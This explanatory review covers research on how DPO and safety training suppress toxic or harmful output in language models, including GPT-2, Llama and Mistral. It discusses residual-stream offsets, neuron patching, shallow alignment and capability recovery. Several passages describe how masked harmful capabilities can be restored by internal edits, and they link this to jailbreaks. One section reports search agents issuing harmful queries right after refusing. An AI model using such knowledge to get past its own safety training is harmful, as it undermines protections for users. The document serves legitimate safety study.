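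This comparison can't explain why the models' behaviour changed. After DPO, they produced much less toxic text even though their weights were nearly the same, so either a few tiny changes had large effects or many tiny changes added up.

### How GPT-2's toxic neurons stopped firing

The researchers first looked at where in the network a toxic word becomes likely. They used 295 prompts for which GPT-2's next token was a particular swear word. At each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream, a technique called the logit lens. In the original model, the word's probability rose most at MLP layers, but after DPO it rose far less.

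They then measured the activations of toxic neurons while the model wrote 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts. The average activation dropped for all five neurons that they show. An activation depends only on k · x, and the key vectors had hardly moved, so the drop had to come mainly from the residual stream:

δ = x after DPO − x before DPO

Lee and colleagues call δ an offset. Just before the MLP in layer 19, it pointed in much the same direction for different prompts. They call the residual streams that make a neuron fire its activation region. In their account, the offset moves the residual stream out of toxic neurons' activation regions.

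To find the source of the offset, they compared it with the small changes DPO had made to value vectors in earlier layers. To their surprise, most of these vectors in the layers approaching layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset.

GPT-2's activation function explains the reversal. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For an input of −1, Φ is about 0.16, so the output is about −0.16. An inactive neuron therefore usually has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so it adds a small amount of its value vector with the sign reversed.

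Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers. A toxic neuron in a late layer has the key vector (1, 0), so it fires when the first number is positive. An earlier neuron is inactive, with an activation of −0.16. DPO moves the earlier neuron's value vector towards the toxic region, from (0.30, 0.50) to (0.31, 0.50).

| | Value vector | Activation | What the neuron adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
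| Before DPO | (0.30, 0.50) | −0.16 | (−0.0480, −0.0800) |
| After DPO | (0.31, 0.50) | −0.16 | (−0.0496, −0.0800) |
| Change | (+0.01, 0) | none | (−0.0016, 0) |

Although the value vector moved right, the stream moved left, away from the toxic region. One such neuron makes almost no difference, but a thousand would shift the stream's first number by −1.6. A first number of 1.5 would become −0.1, and the toxic neuron's activation would drop from 1.40 to about −0.05. GPT-2 medium has 77,824 neurons before layer 19, counting layers from zero as the paper does.

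If the earlier neuron had been active, the same change to its value vector would have pushed the stream towards the toxic region. The explanation therefore holds only if most of the earlier neurons were inactive on these prompts, and their measured average activations were mostly negative. Lee and colleagues argue that spreading the offset over so many neurons let GPT-2 keep its ordinary behaviour, and they suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model caused this spread.

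The evidence for the offset is that several measurements fit together well. The stream moved consistently, the toxic neurons fired less, and the earlier changes had the right directions and signs. But the researchers did not add the offset alone to the original GPT-2 to see whether toxicity fell as much as it had under DPO. They also did not measure how much of DPO's effect came from the toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later put that share at 2.5% to 24% across four models.

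### Gates in Llama 2

Llama 2 uses a different kind of MLP layer, the gated linear unit, several versions of which Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. He found that they improved language models but offered no explanation, crediting "divine benevolence". Each neuron has two sets of input weights, a and b, in place of one key vector, and its activation is a product:

m = σ(a · x) × (b · x)

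The first factor is the gate. When it is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, however large the second factor is. If the gate is 0.5 and the second factor is 0.4, the activation is 0.20. Halving both factors reduces the activation to 0.05.

In Llama 2, both factors that scale the top toxic neurons' value vectors fell after DPO, so the model added less of those vectors to the residual stream. As in GPT-2, the toxic vectors remained, but their neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues did not find that value vectors in earlier layers shifted to produce an offset in Llama 2.

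The explanation for Llama 2 is less complete than the one for GPT-2, because the paper shows where the drop occurred but not what caused it. The weights a and b had hardly changed in Llama 2 either, so small changes must still have added up in the residual stream, in the gates' own weights or in both. The offset is therefore best read as a finding about GPT-2.

### Whether the capability is recoverable

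When the researchers tried to undo DPO's effect, toxicity returned fully in GPT-2, to 0.458. In Llama 2 it returned only partly, to at most 0.244, compared with 0.359 originally.

The GPT-2 result is strong evidence that the model still had what it needed to write toxic text, but weaker evidence that DPO had worked by silencing the toxic neurons, because neurons that promote toxic words could make a model toxic again even if DPO had reduced its toxicity mainly by other means. The partial result for Llama 2 could mean that the test missed some of the relevant neurons or DPO had also changed something else.

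Lee and colleagues presented their findings as an explanation of why people can jailbreak aligned models, or get around their safety training, and hoped the findings would lead to sturdier methods. The link to jailbreaks is plausible, since a prompt might push the residual stream back into a toxic region, but they did not test any jailbreak prompts. They brought back toxic behaviour by changing the models' internals, so their experiments don't show whether a prompt could do the same.

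## Later tests of the bypass explanation, 2024 to 2026

Lee and colleagues had left open how much of DPO's effect came from silencing toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues put the share at 31.8% in a 2024 workshop paper, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*. Lee joined its four authors for the full study, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They found a smaller share in each of four models and called the 2024 explanation incomplete.

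### How much the toxic neurons contribute

The 31.8% comes from adding up how far the neurons' outputs moved along the toxicity probe's direction during DPO. A second workshop paper, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), used the same method and reported only 4.9%. The figures probably differ because the papers counted different neurons. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), another version of the work, the 4.9% covers only the toxic neurons that had a positive activation before DPO, 36 of the 128 examined.

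Movement along a probe's direction is only a proxy for how toxic the text is. Activation patching measures the effect on the text itself by copying activations from one model into another. The researchers set the 128 toxic neurons in the original GPT-2 to their average activations after DPO and let all the other neurons respond as usual. If the toxic neurons accounted for DPO's whole effect, the patched model's text should be no more toxic than the DPO model's.

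Partly silencing the 128 toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.404, a fifth of the reduction from DPO, which lowered it to 0.208. Switching the neurons off completely gave 0.409, so stronger silencing would not have helped. Lee's earlier subtraction of a single toxic value vector had lowered the score much further, so it must have shifted the residual stream more than the toxic neurons normally do.

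For the EMNLP study, Yang and colleagues patched 256 neurons per model and scored the text with a different toxicity classifier, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2024. GPT-2's share works out as:

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
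| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share due to toxic neurons | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would make its share 18.2%. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if at least one of the ten tokens it promotes most is toxic. GPT-2, the model behind Lee's original explanation, has 59 such neurons, and they account for 19.7% of the reduction. The other models have between 3 and 14, which account for less than 2%, so the explanation fits GPT-2 best.

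The patch gives each neuron one average value for all prompts, so it can miss effects that depend on when a neuron fires. It also tests only the last step of the 2024 explanation. GPT-2's residual stream moved away from the toxic regions, and because the stream feeds the output directly, that shift could make toxic words less likely even if the toxic neurons had little effect.

### Four groups of neurons

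A neuron with activation m and value vector v contributes m × (v · w) along the toxicity direction w, so the sign depends on both factors. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity still adds to toxicity if its activation is negative. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contributions fell during DPO into four groups, shown here with made-up numbers:

| Value vector | v · w | Activation before and after | Contribution before and after |
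|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | 0.5 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Toxic, negative activation | 0.5 | −0.10, −0.14 | −0.05, −0.07 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −0.5 | 0.20, 0.24 | −0.10, −0.12 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −0.5 | −0.10, −0.06 | 0.05, 0.03 |

Each neuron's contribution falls by 0.02. The 2024 explanation covered only neurons of the kind in the top row.

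The four groups are just the possible combinations of two signs, so the division of neurons between them is more informative than their existence. In the three larger models, each group holds between 20% and 30% of the neurons whose contributions fell. In GPT-2, 90% of these neurons have negative activations, because most of its neurons are slightly negative on average. The old explanation doesn't hold for GPT-2 even with a very broad definition of a toxic neuron. Patching the entire top-row group, about 4,000 neurons, brought its score to 0.407, which is 41% of DPO's reduction. Also patching the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations brought it to 0.216, almost as low as DPO.

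Only 52% to 58% of all neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as balancing these opposing effects, but their statistics suggest a less orderly process. The change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with how closely its value vector matched the toxicity probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they call the changes "largely random". A small shift in the residual stream changes the activations of nearly all later neurons. Because DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of whole answers, it doesn't push training to correct the neurons that move the wrong way as long as the total improves.

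Patching all four groups at once lowered toxicity further than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. The researchers attribute the larger reductions to leaving out the neurons that had moved towards toxicity. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2. Movement along the probe's direction therefore predicts how toxic the text will be. But the researchers had selected the four groups based on what DPO did to the neurons, and the groups included more than half the network, so it is unsurprising that patching them roughly reproduced DPO.

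### Lowering toxicity without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to imitate DPO without using the DPO model. They sorted neurons by the signs of their original activations and value vectors, and picked the 55% that were most closely aligned with the probe. They then changed each activation by 1% in whichever direction reduced toxicity. In the table above, this means multiplying activations by 0.99 in the top and bottom rows and by 1.01 in the two middle rows.

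| Toxicity / F1 | Original | DPO | Four groups patched | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.139 / 0.170 | 0.203 / 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.278 / 0.207 | 0.241 / 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.260 / 0.213 | 0.216 / 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.138 / 0.209 | 0.125 / 0.202 |

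The edit matched DPO at reducing toxicity in Llama and beat it in the other three models, and it raised perplexity less than DPO did. But F1, which measures overlap with real Wikipedia text, fell in every model and was lower than after DPO. Editing 80% of the neurons lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186. The abstract's claim that the method "outperforms DPO" therefore depends on how much weight F1 is given.

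In a simpler version that didn't use the probe, the researchers calculated the toxicity direction by subtracting the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "peace", from that of five swear words. With 60% of the neurons edited, this version beat DPO on Gemma and Mistral and fell slightly short of it on the other two models.

These findings depend on a single direction for toxicity, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation. When they used three directions in GPT-2, roughly for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another, so the four groups no longer made sense. The study also covers only one task and no model above eight billion parameters. The authors expect similar groups for other two-sided concepts, such as biased and unbiased text, but leave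 that for later work.

The finding that DPO hardly changes the weights held up well. In all four models, the value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. The masking claim follows fairly naturally from the weights, but the claim about disturbances is a prediction, since they did not disturb the DPO models to see how easily toxicity returned.

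### Whether the KL penalty spreads the changes

Lee and colleagues conjectured that DPO makes many tiny changes instead of a few large ones because of its KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the original. KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over the next token. The main reason for the conjecture was that *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) had found very localised changes after ordinary fine-tuning, which usually has no such penalty.

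In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. Many of the new examples had exactly one more b than a, so the model could often get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They call such a thin correction a wrapper. When the model had seen few b-counting examples in pretraining, fine-tuning badly damaged its ability to count a's. Yet a linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations, and if the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability.

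The results differ sharply from those with DPO, but the KL penalty is only one of many differences between the two experiments. A few neurons can add one to a count, whereas making text less toxic affects a large part of the vocabulary. The low learning rate may also matter, since Jain and colleagues found that the old skill survived better at the lower of their two learning rates. Weights can therefore stay close to their starting point without a penalty.

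Yang and colleagues repeat the conjecture as "likely" and add that preserving a model's language ability might require accepting shallow safety. They tuned the penalty strength separately for each model, from 0.02 to 0.1, but did not compare different strengths on the same model. Doing so with everything else fixed would be a simple test. If Lee is right, the changes should become larger and more concentrated as the penalty weakens.

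### Beyond toxicity and DPO

Safety training mostly teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and there is evidence that it too changes the models little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained versions. They gave both versions the same harmful instructions and answers, and found that the models' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens of each answer than later on.

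A few tokens can be enough to produce a refusal because a base model already tends to continue one once it has begun. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Training that only makes this opening more likely will therefore look very successful in ordinary tests.

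This supports the general idea of a bypass, though the mechanism differs from the one in GPT-2. Lee's prompts were half-finished sentences with no natural place for a refusal, so DPO had to change word choice throughout the text. A change concentrated in a few tokens is also compatible with one spread over many neurons. A model uses the same weights at every token, and many small changes to them can still have most of their effect at the start of an answer.

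The depth of the effect also depends on the training. Qi and colleagues extended it by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much as standard DPO, summed over the tokens of each answer. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so the gain extended beyond the opening. This is good evidence that shallowness is not a fixed property of preference training. It leaves open whether the capability is gone, because stronger suppression of an intact capability would produce the same measurements.

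*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that models still represent harmfulness long after the opening tokens. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through responses and trained linear probes on the activations there. The probes separated harmful from harmless responses more and more clearly as the responses went on, while activations at the responses' ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore represent that a text is harmful and still continue writing it.

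Lee has also studied capabilities that models have but do not show. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed generative models as they learned simple synthetic concepts. At certain points in training, the researchers could make a model manipulate a concept by intervening on its activations when ordinary prompts still could not. These were toy models that were still learning, so the results provide little direct evidence about safety training. But they show that failure under ordinary prompts is poor evidence that a capability is absent, which matters for any claim that a capability has been removed.

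Lee co-authored *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that had learned to refuse and were then trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The paper concluded that this further training misaligns instruction-tuned models, and observed that searches remained harmful even right after a refusal. This could happen because refusal training only thinly masks harmful behavior or, more simply, because the models learned to refuse in their answers but never learned anything about search queries. The choice of reward may also matter. According to *COMPASS* (2026), an earlier method called SafeSearch adds a reward for safe queries but leaves the agent's other actions without such supervision.

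### Removing a capability instead of masking it

At the end of their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues asked whether another method could eliminate the toxic regions if DPO leaves them in place. They pointed to earlier work that had removed pathways responsible for toxic text, and wondered what would happen if training updated only the weights that elicit it. They also suggested adding new layers solely to suppress unwanted behaviour, though this too would mask the toxic regions rather than eliminate them.

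The patching results make removing toxicity from a model look harder than it did in 2024. Switching off GPT-2's 128 most toxic neurons reduced toxicity by less than a fifth as much as DPO did, so deleting them would leave the model still quite toxic. If many thousands of neurons each contribute a little, and most of them also have other functions, there may be no small group of neurons to delete.

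One alternative is never to teach the capability. Jain and colleagues ran a small test of this with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned models that could write plot twists to stop writing them, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they trained a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. If fine-tuning had really removed the capability, the fine-tuned models should have relearned it no faster than the control learned it.

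The models relearned to write twists faster than the control did. After 30 training steps, between 44% and 88% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% for the control. However, some of these models had never fully stopped writing twists, and still included them in up to 69% of their stories when retraining began. The fairest comparison is between the control and the two models that also started at 12%. Those two reached 44% and 56% after 30 steps. After 3,000 steps they were at 81% and 75%, and the control was at 81%.

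Leaving twists out of the pretraining data therefore slowed relearning but did not prevent it. A model that can already write stories can probably learn plot twists easily. Capabilities that depend on a lot of specialised knowledge should take much longer to relearn, so filtering the pretraining data would be more useful for them than for swearing or insults.
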